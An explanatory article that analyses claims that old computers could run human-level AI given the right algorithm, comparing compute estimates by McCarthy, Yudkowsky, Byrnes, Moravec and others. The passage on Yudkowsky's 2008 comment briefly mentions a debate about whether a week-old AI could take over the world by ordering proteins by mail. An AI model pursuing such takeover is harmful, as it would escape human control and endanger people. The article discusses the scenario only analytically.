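# Claims that existing computers already suffice for superhuman AI given the right algorithm

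## What the claim says and the terms needed to judge it

In the 2000s and 2010s, a number of AI researchers and writers held that the computers of their day, or much older ones, could run a mind at least as capable as a human's if anyone knew the right program. John McCarthy, the computer scientist who named artificial intelligence, made this claim in *What is Artificial Intelligence?* (2007), a set of questions and answers for the general reader. He wrote that in his opinion the computers of thirty years earlier, about 1977, were "fast enough if only we knew how to program them".

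Forecasts of AI at the time usually started from hardware. For example, Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, compared estimates of the brain's processing power with the growth of computer speed, and made the case that superhuman AI would arrive within the first third of the 21st century. Grace (2015) describes two extremes, with most opinions falling between them. At one extreme, the brain uses easy algorithmic ideas, and human-level AI arrives more or less when a large project can afford as much computing power as a brain has. At the other, the brain has big algorithmic secrets, and making up for not knowing them would take an unimaginable amount of hardware. McCarthy was close to the second extreme, but he added that a modest machine will be enough once people learn the secrets.

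McCarthy's claim is conditional and does not imply a date for human-level AI. He reported that most AI researchers thought new fundamental ideas were necessary, and that nobody could therefore predict when human-level AI would arrive. Similarly, the Romans had the cloth and fire needed for a hot-air balloon, but nobody flew in one until 1783. Someone can consistently believe that a 1977 computer would suffice and that AI is two centuries away.

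One can also blame software for the lack of AI without believing that a small machine is enough. Berglas (2008), in *Artificial Intelligence Will Kill Our Grandchildren (Singularity)*, thought that hardware rarely held AI research back and that the problem was not knowing how to write the software. Yet he estimated that matching the brain would take about ten thousand desktop computers. He based this on speech recognition, which a desktop could do almost as well as a person and which, by his rough guess, uses well over 0.01% of the brain.

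### Four meanings of "suffice"

The question has to include speed because, as McCarthy points out, people can program a computer to simulate any kind of machine. With enough memory and time, an old computer could therefore run almost anything. Human-level AI here means a program that can do the intellectual work of a capable human at about human speed. Some writers set a higher standard. Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, asks for the scientific inventiveness of the mathematician John von Neumann. Even with human-level AI defined, "suffice" can mean four different things.

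The most generous meaning is that the computer could run a mind *designed by a superintelligence*. In a conversation that Byrnes quotes, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, guessed that a superintelligence could probably get human-equivalent thought at human speed out of a 286, an Intel chip from 1982. This is a guess about the smallest program that could do this, whoever writes it, and no superintelligence exists to test it.

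A machine might instead be enough to run a mind *designed by humans*. Yudkowsky was more cautious here. He would not be surprised if human ingenuity eventually reduced the hardware needed to a 1995 home computer and no further, and he did not know whether getting close to that would take a hundred years or a thousand. Aspden (2012), a blogger, thought that if people could work out what the brain is doing, cheap desktop hardware could do the same thing ten times faster. Byrnes makes the case for a 2023 gaming PC, allowing about three years of improvement after it becomes widely known how to build such an AI. Whether a machine is enough in this sense therefore also depends on how long people have had to improve the program, because the first version that works may be far bigger than the one they end up with.

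*Training* is the process by which a computer extracts a modern AI system's knowledge from data, and it usually takes vastly more computing than a single use of the result. McCarthy's phrase about knowing how to program computers suggests a mind that people program by hand, in which case training might take little computing. But he also discussed the old idea of a "child machine" that would learn from reading and experience, and expected it to work eventually.

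The last meaning is *discovery*. Researchers mostly do not know in advance which method will work, so they run trials, which also use computing. A finished program could be small enough to run on a home computer even if finding it required far larger machines.

Evidence for one of these is only sometimes evidence for another. A machine that can train a mind in reasonable time can presumably run it, and if a machine can run a mind that people designed, a superintelligence should be able to design one at least as good for the same machine. Neither inference works in reverse. Discovery is somewhat separate, because a researcher might find the method with pencil and paper or in small experiments, and need a big machine only for the training.

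### Running, training and discovery compute

In the field, "compute" means the amount of calculation a job takes. Its unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), which is one addition or multiplication of two decimal numbers. A machine's speed is the number of these operations it performs each second, written FLOP/s.

A program that tells photographs of cats from photographs of dogs can illustrate the three kinds of compute, using numbers made up for easy arithmetic. The program is a neural network with a million weights, the adjustable numbers that determine its answer. In the simplest design, each weight is used in one multiplication and one addition per photograph, so classifying one photograph takes two million FLOP, which is the running compute. The machine speed needed depends on how quickly the owner wants answers. Ten photographs a second would take 20 million FLOP/s.

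The weights start out random, and the computer has to find good values for them. Suppose it goes through 100,000 labelled photographs ten times. For each one, it computes the network's answer and then how to adjust every weight to improve that answer. Together, these steps take roughly three times as much computation as the answer alone. The total is six trillion FLOP. This is the training compute, and it is needed only once.

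The designer, however, did not know at first how many weights to use or how to connect them. If she trained 200 versions before one worked well, she used 1.2 quadrillion FLOP in total, which is the discovery compute.

A machine that does a million of these operations a second, a generous figure for a 286, would classify a photograph in two seconds. Training would take it about ten weeks, and the designer's 200 attempts would take 38 years. Someone who saw only the finished program would correctly conclude that the old machine was fast enough to run it, but would learn very little about whether anyone could have produced the program with it.

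Nobody knows how the computation needed to train a human-level AI compares with the computation needed to run one. Byrnes compares two guesses at the ratio. A newborn becomes a competent engineer after about twenty years of brain activity, so the "training" takes roughly 20 times as much computation as a year of the engineer's work. Holden Karnofsky, a grant-maker who writes about AI, put the same ratio for AI systems at several hundred million, apparently by extrapolating from language models. The two figures differ by a factor of about ten million, and Byrnes admits he has no great explanation for the difference. If the low ratio is right, twenty machines that can each run such a mind could train one in about a year, provided the work divides neatly among them. If the high ratio is right, showing that a desktop can run such a mind leaves almost every question about training it unanswered.

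### The machines

The older literature measures speed in MIPS, millions of instructions per second. An instruction is a single basic step of a processor, such as fetching a number from memory, comparing two numbers or adding them. The usual reference machine was the VAX-11/780, a minicomputer of 1977 rated at 1 MIPS. The Cray-1, a supercomputer from two years earlier, ran at about 160 MIPS, so "the computers of 30 years ago" can refer to machines of very different speeds. The measure is crude because processors differ in how much they get done per instruction, and published ratings of even a single chip vary, with those for the 286 at 12 MHz ranging from 1.28 to 2.66 MIPS.

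Converting MIPS into FLOP/s adds more error. Grace uses a formula that Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom fitted to real computers in 2008:

millions of FLOP/s ≈ 2.3 × MIPS^0.89

The formula is suitable for little more than order-of-magnitude estimates. For a 286, it gives a few million FLOP/s, although that chip has no floating-point circuits, which come on an optional companion chip.

The machines named in this debate span about four decades. *Is it possible to prevent AGI* mentions Yudkowsky's 1995 home computer and Byrnes's gaming PC with an Nvidia RTX 4090 graphics card. It suggests that to be sure a computer couldn't run human-level AI, one might have to go back to the home computers of about 1985.

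| Machine | MIPS | FLOP/s | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel 286, 1982 | 1 to 3 | no floating-point circuits | 16 MB at most, usually 1 MB or less |
| Pentium desktop, 1996 | about 380 | about 4 × 10⁸ | typically 16 to 32 MB |
| Core i7 desktop, 2008 | about 80,000 | about 5 × 10¹⁰ | 2 GB or more |
| Nvidia RTX 4090, 2022 | not comparable | 8.3 × 10¹³ | 24 GB |
| Large AI data centre, 2026, counted as 100,000 graphics cards | not comparable | 10¹⁹ to 10²⁰ | about 2.4 million GB |

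The dates of the first three chips come from Intel's *Microprocessor Quick Reference Guide*, which also lists their clock speeds: up to 12 MHz for the 286, 200 MHz for the Pentium of June 1996 and 2.66 GHz for the Core i7-920 of November 2008. Clock speed rose about 220-fold from the 286 to the i7, but instructions per second rose at least 30,000-fold, because the 286 needed several clock cycles per instruction and the four-core i7 could finish more than twenty instructions per cycle. The Pentium's rating is scaled up from that of a 100 MHz version. The FLOP/s figures for the two desktops come from the conversion formula. The figure of 2 GB for an ordinary PC's memory comes from Berglas, and the speed of the RTX 4090 comes from Byrnes.

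The figures in the last row are calculated, not measured. The lower one assumes every chip is an RTX 4090. The upper one uses Jacob Cannell's estimate, quoted by Byrnes, that graphics chips from about 2022 reach up to 10¹⁵ operations a second in the low-precision arithmetic that suits neural networks. The largest sites of 2026 have more and better chips than this row assumes.

How these speeds compare with a brain depends on the kind of estimate used. A functional estimate measures the computing needed to do what the brain does, without copying how its cells do it. Grace cites two, of about 3 × 10¹³ and 10¹⁶ FLOP/s. A brain emulation simulates a particular brain in enough biological detail to reproduce its behaviour. Grace cites figures from Sandberg and Bostrom of 10¹⁸, 10²² or 10²⁵ FLOP/s for this, depending on how much detail is needed. The RTX 4090 is faster than the lowest of these five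 figures and about a hundred billion times slower than the highest.

The 2008 desktop falls short of even the lowest estimate of the brain's computing by a factor of several hundred, and the 1996 one by a factor of tens of thousands. So anyone who thinks those machines would suffice has to think either that the low estimate is still much too high or that a good program could get by with far less computing than the brain uses. The argument about evolution's wastefulness is meant to support the second view.

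### From human-level to superhuman

McCarthy's remark was about computers fast enough to be intelligent, and Byrnes asks about a human-level mind. Neither is explicitly a claim about superhuman AI, but each becomes one because the large machines in the table exist as well as the small ones. Berglas notes that an AI is just software, so its owner can copy it or move it to a more powerful computer, which nobody can do with a brain.

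The simplest route to superhuman AI is copying. If one graphics card can run one human-level mind, a data centre with 100,000 such cards can run 100,000 of them without further invention. Whether that counts as superhuman depends partly on the definition, since no single copy is smarter than a person. In 2023 anyone could rent eight linked data-centre chips for under $10 an hour. Byrnes argues that a supply of AIs as intelligent as von Neumann at that price would transform the world, even if practical intelligence could go no higher than his.

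The older the machine assumed to be enough, the more copies of the AI modern hardware could run. Suppose a 1996 Pentium with 32 MB of memory were enough. By arithmetic speed alone, a single RTX 4090 equals roughly 200,000 Pentiums, and the data centre, at its lower figure, equals about 20 billion. The data centre's memory would hold only around 75 million copies, but each could then think some 250 times faster than a human. These are theoretical upper limits, and real programs lose a good deal of performance when moved to a different kind of hardware.

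Making one mind faster is less certain than making more of them, because modern chips get most of their speed by doing many things at once. That helps only if the program's work splits into parts that can run at the same time. McCarthy saw no advantage in parallelism for its own sake and called parallel machines "somewhat awkward to program".

A third possibility is to make the program larger, with more memory and more calculation behind each thought. This assumes that intelligence grows with size. Byrnes responds to an objection to his own question, which is that if a gaming PC is enough for human-level intelligence, a massive cluster is enough for radically superhuman intelligence, so what matters is who owns the clusters. He does not dispute the premise, but he disputes the conclusion because he doubts that the owners would use their clusters to protect everyone else from careless people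 with gaming PCs.

A hardware overhang exists when there is far more computing power than a newly found algorithm needs. If the claim is true in either of its "running" senses, the world has had an overhang for years. The first people to find the algorithm could then run it on many machines without waiting for anyone to build more, which affects how abruptly AI would pass human ability.

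## McCarthy's and Yudkowsky's case that old computers would do

### McCarthy on computation and understanding

McCarthy called his view of the 1977 machines "my own opinion" and contrasted it with the view that AI needed much faster computers as well as new ideas. He did not estimate how much computation a mind needs. Support for his opinion has to come from other answers in the same document, about what the programs of his day lacked.

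One of those answers starts from a hypothesis of Arthur Jensen, a researcher on human intelligence, that all normal people have the same intellectual mechanisms and differ only in quantities. McCarthy took these quantities to be speed, short-term memory and the ability to form accurate long-term memories. He thought the reverse was true of computers, which had plenty of speed and memory but only the mechanisms that program designers understood well enough to write down. As a result, programs could do some things that children normally learn as teenagers, but not some things that two-year-olds can do.

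McCarthy argued more generally that whenever people do better than computers at a task, or computers need a lot of computation to match them, the designers don't understand the mechanisms needed to do the task efficiently. If so, a researcher whose program is too slow should suspect a missing idea before asking for a more powerful computer.

McCarthy's main example was chess. By 2007 chess programs played at grandmaster level, but in his view they did it by "substituting large amounts of computation for understanding". A master-level machine that cost a few hundred dollars looked at hundreds of thousands of positions. Beating a world champion by brute force took about 200 million positions a second.

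McCarthy thought he could identify one of the missing mechanisms because its absence was obvious in the board game Go, which programs then played very badly. A Go player divides the position into smaller ones, analyses each separately and then works out how they interact. Human chess players do this too, but chess programs treated the board as a whole. He thought they compensated by doing thousands of times as much computation, or many millions of times as much for Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. He predicted that once researchers understood such mechanisms better, they could build human-level chess programs that did far less computation than those of 2007. Anyone can check this prediction by running newer chess programs on old machines.

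McCarthy thought this had not already happened because competition and commerce had taken over computer chess, as if the geneticists of 1910 had organised fruit fly races and concentrated on breeding winners.

One weakness of the comparison with human players is that it counts positions rather than computation. A grandmaster consciously considers very few positions, but the brain may do a great deal of computation to recognise what matters in each. On the lower of the two functional estimates that Grace cites, the brain does the equivalent of 3 × 10¹³ FLOP per second, however few positions the player is considering. So a program can examine millions of times as many positions as a person without doing more computation than the person's brain.

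A second difficulty is that even if better understanding always reduces the computation a task needs, the principle doesn't establish by how much. Someone could accept everything McCarthy wrote about missing mechanisms and conclude only that the computers of 2007 were fast enough. He gave no argument for extending that conclusion to the computers of 1977, though a 2008 desktop executes about 500 times as many instructions per second as a Cray-1 and about 80,000 times as many as a VAX-11/780.

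Theoretical computer science could not have supplied the missing number. McCarthy discussed problems for which every known general method seems to take time that grows exponentially with the problem's size. People often solve particular cases much faster than the general methods guarantee. He thought their success depended on properties of the problems and solving methods that neither the theorists nor AI researchers had precisely identified. He also noted that proving a program to be the shortest that generates a given object, or even close to the shortest, is an unsolvable problem. That result is about length, not speed, but it illustrates how hard it is to show that a smaller program would not be enough.

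### Yudkowsky's comment of December 2008

Yudkowsky reached a similar conclusion by thinking about the brain. In 2008 he and the economist Robin Hanson were debating how quickly AI would go from roughly human ability to far beyond it. On 2 December Hanson published "Whither Manufacturing?", a blog post about future factories, and the comments soon turned to whether a week-old AI could take over the world by ordering a few proteins by mail. According to the book of their debate, Yudkowsky realised during this discussion that he had never written a post attacking calculations of "human-equivalent computing power", and he gave a short version on the spot.

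Yudkowsky was arguing against the roboticist Hans Moravec, who had calculated in 1988 that the supercomputers of 2008 would match the human brain. Yudkowsky agreed that Moravec had got the speed of the computers more or less right. He conceded that, given the sad state of AI theory, nobody had evidence against Moravec's figure for the brain, but he suspected it was too high. He thought one could probably build a mind about as formidable as a human's on a desktop computer from 2008, or maybe even one from 1996. If a superintelligence designed it, something "substantially smaller" would probably be enough. He called all this a very rough estimate with "no real numbers behind it".

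He argued that evolution "wasn't all that clever with our brain design", so a better designer could get the same abilities out of less computation. He also thought the brain's algorithms were very inefficient because neurons fire only about a hundred times a second, too slowly for the brain to use methods that need many steps in sequence.

Yudkowsky gave more detail on the second reason in "Hard Takeoff", a post from the same day. He compared neurons, which take a hundred steps a second, with a processor of the time, which took two billion, a ratio of 20 million. He also cited a rule of thumb from computational neuroscience that anything the brain does in real time must take fewer than a hundred successive steps.

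Neither reason shows that a particular machine would be enough. If the brain's algorithms are wasteful by a factor of ten, the task still needs a supercomputer, though a smaller one than Moravec's. In the comment, Yudkowsky links two desktops with the words "or maybe even", although they differ by a factor of about 200 in instructions per second.

Two days later he returned to Moravec's reasoning and distinguished two gaps in it. Moravec had written at length about how much computing power the brain seems to use, but much less about whether an AI would use the same amount, and little about whether AI's arrival should be dated to the first supercomputer of that size. Only the first gap concerns small computers. The second would remain even if an AI needed exactly as much computing as a brain, because somebody would still have to write the program.

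Yudkowsky's view of chess was close to McCarthy's. Michael Vassar, a commenter on the blog, had observed that people seem to rise in the chess rankings roughly in proportion to the time they spend studying, whereas a search program usually needs exponentially more time to improve as much. Vassar found this bizarre, but Yudkowsky thought it natural because Deep Blue searched the raw tree of possible moves while Kasparov searched the "compressed regularities" of the game. In Yudkowsky's view, more computing helps little when a program has a bad algorithm. He would not have feared Cyc, a large hand-built collection of common-sense facts, even if it had run on a computer the size of the Moon.

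He still thought hardware mattered. Human brains are around four times the size of chimpanzee brains, and he took this as a hint that extra processing power keeps helping on the way to human intelligence, provided that the software improves at least as well as natural selection improved it. But he thought the software had mattered far more, since four chimpanzees together are not as intelligent as one human.

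Hanson replied that the factor of four was far from enough to show that natural selection avoids diminishing returns. He also complained that Yudkowsky kept asking people to believe new theories that no field of research had vetted. That complaint applies at least as well to the desktop estimate, though Hanson was not talking about it.

The field still had no theory that could produce such numbers when Yudkowsky published *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), a paper on how much an AI would gain by working to improve itself. The paper quotes Anders Sandberg's 2010 overview of models of technological speedup, in which Sandberg found a notable lack of models of how an intelligence explosion could occur. He thought this might be the hardest and most important problem in the area.

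### The 286 and the 1995 home computer

Yudkowsky's best-known version of the claim comes from a series of chatroom conversations he held in 2021 with Richard Ngo, a researcher who worked on AI governance. The logs appeared in a collection that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky works, describes as "deliberately highly unedited and raw". He was therefore typing quickly in answer to questions, and what he said depends partly on what he was asked.

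Ngo and Yudkowsky were discussing whether a few great powers could control AI as they control nuclear weapons. Yudkowsky said he would be more cheerful if AI consisted entirely of hardware, with no software that could keep becoming orders of magnitude more efficient. Ngo asked how much improvement better algorithms alone could get out of existing hardware, and cited OpenAI's measurement of a 44-fold improvement in seven years.

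Yudkowsky replied with his guess about a superintelligence and a 286, adding that the mind might have less fine motor control, "or maybe not, I don't know". Ngo then narrowed his question to what human researchers might achieve in, say, a decade. Within a minute, Yudkowsky made his remark about the 1995 home computer, but he spoke of a hundred or a thousand years, which doesn't answer Ngo's question about a decade.

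Yudkowsky's 2021 version named nearly the same machines as his 2008 comment. A desktop from 1996 became a home computer from 1995, and "something substantially smaller" became a 286. The 2021 version also addressed timing. A reader of the 2008 comment could have imagined a clever programmer fitting a mind onto a desktop the following year, but the 2021 version rules this out for a machine as small as the one from 1995.

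Ngo asked whether the view implied a prediction about OpenAI's trend. Yudkowsky answered that making a fixed algorithm more efficient often matters much less than switching to a different one. He accepted the trend for the near future. He thought governments that controlled all the AI chips might keep a dangerous AI locked up for seven years while software reduced its hardware needs 44-fold. But he worried about a change as large as the start of deep learning (the training of neural networks with many layers), after which governments would have to control individual graphics chips.

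Yudkowsky's guess of a hundred or a thousand years for human researchers was cautious. It implies slower progress than OpenAI's trend, at least if the first such program fits in a data centre the size of the large one of 2026. At the lower figure, that data centre is about 20 billion times as fast as a mid-1990s Pentium, and improvement by a factor of 44 every seven years would close the gap in about 44 years. However, OpenAI's figure was for *training* an image classifier to a fixed standard, so it may not carry over to running a mind.

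### What Yudkowsky's later arguments add

In the same conversation Yudkowsky argued more generally against using the brain to estimate how much computation AI needs. People know a lot about how humans and computers consume energy, so nobody would estimate one's consumption from the other's. He argued that such an estimate seems reasonable for computation only because people know so little about how either kind of mind uses it. He thought anyone who learned specific facts about how the first human-level AI uses computation would stop regarding the brain as a good guide.

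Ngo was confused by this and offered his own experience as a counterexample. He had once found the rapid rise of humans a fairly compelling reason to expect a rapid rise of AI. He moved away from Yudkowsky's position as he learned more of the specifics, because a sharp change in culture had caused part of the human rise and would not recur when people train AIs.

Even if Yudkowsky is right, this argument supports the case for old computers less than the two reasons from 2008 do. If the brain's computing power is irrelevant, the true requirement could as easily be above it as below it. Concluding that a home computer would be enough still requires a reason to think the brain is wasteful.

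Yudkowsky said he had specific ideas about how to build such an AI, and that these led him to estimate its computing needs differently. He declined to describe them because he thought that publishing a true theory of how to build powerful AI would be a disservice to the world, and that an argument based on a false one would be unsound. This reasoning is coherent, but outsiders cannot check the ideas behind his estimate.

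Yudkowsky came closer to a direct argument in an earlier conversation with Ngo, on 8 September 2021. While they were discussing what evolution does and does not produce, he imagined an animal that had evolved to play chess. He fully expected current programs to crush it, because chips run faster than neurons and calculate exactly, and some things are impossible with "noisy slow neurons". This adds precision to his second reason of 2008, which was about speed. He immediately warned that the chess example was not a generally reliable argument about what AIs can do.

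Yudkowsky also acknowledged his surprise that AI had gained a great deal of ability through scaling, without improving itself. He thought he had perhaps missed this possibility because he was busy arguing with Hanson. But he still thought, as he told Ngo, that training massive networks on massive amounts of computing was probably not the most efficient way to turn computation into intelligence. His low estimates of the computing needed are for some other method, which nobody has published.

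### Objections to the smallest machines

Byrnes wrote in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* that he knew of no written justification for the remarks about the 286 and the home computer. He found plausible the objection that a 286 is too slow for vision, because processing live video takes at least a few operations on every pixel of every frame, which is already more than the chip can do.

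A small grey image of 320 by 240 pixels has 76,800 pixels. A simple filter that compares each pixel with its neighbours takes nine multiplications and nine additions per pixel. At 13 clock cycles for a multiplication and seven for an addition, a 12 MHz chip needs a little over a second per image, which is too slow to catch a ball. But a good programmer would not process every pixel. Processing one in sixteen cuts the time to about 0.07 seconds, and once the program has found the ball, it can search only the area around it. The problem doesn't arise if the mind doesn't need to catch balls, and Yudkowsky had already allowed for clumsiness.

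Byrnes's own objection, about memory, is harder to avoid because a 286 can address at most 16 MB, whoever writes the program. That would hold the plain text of roughly 27 books of 100,000 words each. He suspects the world is too complicated for anyone to do what humans do with so little stored knowledge. A program can sometimes work things out instead of storing them, but he thinks the 286 is too slow for that.

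The same objection also applies to the 1996 desktop, though Byrnes didn't take it that far. That machine was hundreds of times faster than a 286, but its memory was typically at most twice the older chip's maximum. It usually had a hard disk of about a gigabyte, which could store far more but was much slower to read. If 16 MB is hopeless, then the case for the 1996 desktop depends on a mind that keeps most of its knowledge on disk and rarely needs to look at much of it at once. Yudkowsky's two reasons are both about wasted computation and don't address how much a mind has to know.

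### The commoner view that software was the bottleneck

Many people in the 2010s blamed software for the absence of human-level AI but made much weaker claims than McCarthy or Yudkowsky. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, judged that software was the biggest bottleneck on the path to AI because nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms. Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion*, described the hardware overhang that might follow if the algorithms proved extremely hard to find while computers kept improving. The computer scientist Stuart Russell (2019), in *Human Compatible*, listed several conceptual breakthroughs that he thought researchers still had to make, including some in understanding language and in building up knowledge over time.

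Like Berglas's argument, none of these requires a small machine, and they need different evidence from McCarthy's claim. They can show that software is the bottleneck by showing that more computing would not have helped at the time. Yudkowsky gave Ngo an example from the history of neural networks. For a long time, he said, big networks did not work. The training signal grew out of control or died away as it passed back through many layers, so networks had only a few. In about 2006 Geoffrey Hinton and Ruslan Salakhutdinov proposed training the layers one at a time first, which gave the whole network a better starting point. Yudkowsky was unsure of the exact date and names, but he credited this work with starting modern deep learning.

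Ngo was not convinced. It seemed to him that neural networks had been improving fairly continuously over many decades, and he wanted someone who knew the history better to look into it. Even if Yudkowsky's account is correct and a larger computer would not have fixed the networks of the 1990s, it does not follow that a 1990s computer could have run the networks that came later, let alone a human-level mind.

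### Which meaning of "suffice" each author had in mind

McCarthy's claim was about running a mind that people designed. The "we" in "if only we knew how to program them" refers to human programmers, and his principle is about the computation a finished program uses. He did not claim that a 1977 computer could do the learning that a "child machine" would need, and he left open how much computing it might take to discover the missing ideas.

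In both 2008 and 2021, Yudkowsky made two claims about running a mind on a small machine. He wrote both times that the machine could "probably" run a mind designed by a superintelligence. He was less confident about a mind designed by humans. In 2008 he wrote that he suspected the machine could run one, and in 2021 that he "wouldn't be surprised" if it could. He did not say in either year that the machine could also train the mind. His hundred or thousand years allows for a very long period of discovery, and he did not say what computers the researchers would use during that time.

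Chalmers, Muehlhauser and Salamon, and Russell made none of the four claims about a 1977 computer or a home computer from the 1990s.

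## Moravec's and Hanson's case that AI waits for powerful hardware

In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), Hans Moravec argued that AI tends to improve at the same pace as researchers get faster machines. His work programming robots to see shaped this view. He reported that a program could track a white line in live video at 1 MIPS. At 10 MIPS it could follow a complicated grey patch, which was enough to guide a smart bomb, and at 100 MIPS it could follow a road. Finding solid objects in clutter seemed to take 10,000 MIPS, an estimate he based on programs that needed about an hour to do it at 10 MIPS.

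### Scaling up from the retina

That list ended far below human ability, so Moravec needed another way to estimate the rest. He chose the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because neuroscientists understood it unusually well and robot vision programs already performed similar functions.

The optic nerve carries the retina's output along about a million fibres, each of which signals an edge or a movement in one small patch of the image. Moravec took the retina to process about ten images a second. A vision program needed about 100 instructions to detect one edge or one movement. Matching the retina therefore takes

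100 instructions × 1,000,000 detections × 10 images per second = 1 billion instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS.

Moravec put the volume of the whole brain, about 1,500 cubic centimetres, at 100,000 times that of the retina. Scaling up his estimate of the retina's computing power by that factor gives 100 million MIPS for the brain. Grace converts this to about 3 × 10¹³ FLOP/s, the lower of her two functional estimates.

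The multiplication by volume is the most doubtful step. By Moravec's figures, the brain has only 1,000 times as many neurons as the retina (100 billion versus 100 million). Scaling by neurons would have given a million MIPS, about twelve times the speed of a 2008 desktop. The argument for volume is that a typical neuron in the brain has many more connections than one in the retina, and connections take up room. Both measures are reasonable, but their results differ by a factor of a hundred. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, Moravec had estimated the brain's speed at 10 trillion operations a second, a tenth of his later figure.

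Moravec's estimate is for very efficient programs that reproduce what groups of a thousand neurons achieve together, without copying each neuron. His total allows each neuron 1,000 instructions a second, which he thought was probably too few to simulate a real one. The estimate therefore already includes some of the reduction in computation that McCarthy expected from understanding, at least the part that vision researchers had found for the retina. It also assumes that the rest of the brain does as much useful work per cubic centimetre as the retina. Someone who thinks evolution made the eye efficient but not abstract reasoning would reject that assumption and arrive at a lower figure.

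Moravec checked his estimate of the brain's computing power against chess. Deep Blue examined 200 million positions a second, and an ordinary computer needed about 16,000 instructions per position, so it would have needed about 3 million MIPS to match Deep Blue's special chips at chess. That is a thirtieth of his estimate for the brain. He thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess, and took the closeness of their match as support for the estimate. This is weak evidence, because nobody had measured that fraction, and a tenth or a thousandth might have seemed just as plausible. If McCarthy was right that Deep Blue did many millions of times more computation than a program with better understanding would need, its speed doesn't show how much computation Kasparov's brain was doing.

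Moravec's memory estimate strengthens the case against small machines. He assumed that each of the brain's 100 trillion synapses, the connections between neurons, stores about one byte, for a total of 100 million megabytes. That is one megabyte per MIPS, which was also the usual ratio in computers. By this estimate, the 1996 desktop had about one three-millionth of the memory needed.

### Thirty years at 1 MIPS

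Many veteran AI researchers scoffed at forecasts like Moravec's and found a timeline of a few centuries more believable. Computers had become much faster over half a century, yet the researchers' machines had barely matched insects. Moravec replied that AI research had not been using the faster computers. General computer power grew 100,000-fold between 1960 and 1990, but the power available to a single AI program stayed at about 1 MIPS.

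The few AI centres of the 1950s had the largest computers of the day. Then funding shrank and the number of research groups grew, so AI researchers used the progress in hardware to buy cheaper computers instead of faster ones. For most of the 1970s they used the PDP-10, which ran at just under 1 MIPS. In the early 1980s many groups bought VAX computers, which cost $100,000 and ran at 1 MIPS. By the middle of the decade an individual researcher could get the same speed from a $10,000 workstation, and by 1990 from a $1,000 personal computer.

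Moravec blamed this mostly on money, but also on habit and "a lingering opinion that the early machines really should have been powerful enough". McCarthy still defended that opinion in 2007.

After 1990 the power available to AI programs doubled every year and reached 500 MIPS by 1998. Programs began to read text and recognise speech, and robots drove across the country. In 1996 a program called EQP ran for five weeks on a 50 MIPS computer and proved a conjecture in algebra that mathematicians had failed to settle for sixty years.

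Moravec used chess as a comparison group. Computer companies wanted the publicity, so they lent chess programmers their best machines throughout the thirty years when other AI researchers worked with 1 MIPS. Chess programs improved steadily from beginner level in 1956 to world champion level in 1997. Moravec attributed the improvement to a handful of good ideas, large stores of openings and endings, careful tuning, and especially a ten-million-fold increase in the number of move sequences a machine could explore.

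This evidence doesn't prove that a 1 MIPS machine is too slow for the right program. McCarthy would also have expected thirty years of poor progress, because he thought nobody had the right ideas. But he would have expected faster machines to help little until someone had them, and Moravec's account fits the 1990s better.

The history is better evidence about the hardware needed to discover and train AI programs than about the hardware needed to run them. A 1 MIPS machine could have run EQP's proof search in just under five years, so 1970s hardware was in a sense sufficient. But hardly anyone would develop a program by waiting five years to see whether each version worked.

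Computing power also changed which methods were worth using. At the end of the 1980s, on 10 MIPS computers, programs that read printed text relied on hand-built detectors for parts of letters. Programs that could learn an unusual typeface from examples appeared once computers passed 100 MIPS. Moravec's explanation was that learning did better because the larger programs had too many settings for people to choose well. Someone with a 1 MIPS machine would have had good reason to think hand-crafting was better.

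### Why brain emulation needs far more

The much larger figures for the brain come from a different kind of calculation. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) is a roadmap for emulating a brain, starting from a detailed scan. The builders would need a complete inventory of the brain's parts and the rules by which each part changes from one moment to the next, but they would not have to understand how the brain thinks.

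The computing required is the number of things the program tracks, times the operations needed to update each one, times the number of updates per second. These are some of the levels of detail that Sandberg and Bostrom considered:

| Level of detail | What the program tracks | Operations per update | Updates per second | FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groups of neurons | 10¹³ connections between groups | 1 | 100 | 10¹⁵ |
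| Spiking network | 10¹⁵ connections between single neurons | 10 | 1,000 | 10¹⁸ |
| Electrical behaviour within neurons | 10¹⁵ compartments | 1,000 | 10,000 | 10²² |
| Chemistry within neurons | 100 substances in each of 10¹⁶ compartments | 1,000 | 10,000 | 10²⁵ |
| Single molecules | 10²⁵ molecules | 1,000 | 10¹⁵ | 10⁴³ |

A spiking network treats a neuron as a unit that adds up incoming signals and fires when they are strong enough. (The factors in that row actually multiply to 10¹⁹, but all these figures are only orders of magnitude.) Real neurons are long and branched, and their voltage varies from place to place. A program that tracks the voltage has to divide each neuron into about 10,000 compartments, do more work on each, and update them more often, because the voltage changes within a single firing. Adding chemistry means tracking a hundred substances in each compartment. At the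 level of single molecules, most of the further increase in computation comes from more frequent updates, because molecular events are so brief that the program needs 10¹⁵ updates per second.

These numbers measure something different from Moravec's functional estimate, because the roadmap is about copying a brain without knowing which of its details matter. Sandberg and Bostrom compare this with emulating an old computer. The emulation program reproduces the machine's processor and memory but ignores the electronics inside them, which would take a lot of computing and add little. Engineers can leave the electronics out because they know what the components are for. Nobody knows this for most of the brain, so a cautious brain emulation has to include details that may turn out not to matter. Someone can therefore accept every estimate in the table and still believe that a 1996 desktop would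 be enough for the right program.

Emulation supports the hardware view in one respect, because it could produce human-level AI without a new theory of intelligence. Sandberg and Bostrom projected that sometime between 2019 and 2042, $1 million would buy enough computing to run a spiking network in real time. If that level of detail is enough and someone can scan a brain, human-level AI does not require the ideas McCarthy thought were missing.

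The futurist Ray Kurzweil's figure falls between Moravec's and the spiking network's. In 1999 he multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second per connection, which gives 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second. He later used 10¹⁶, the higher of the two functional estimates that Grace cites. Kurzweil counted calculations at every connection, whereas Moravec counted only the results that the retina delivers.

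### Hanson on old methods and stored knowledge

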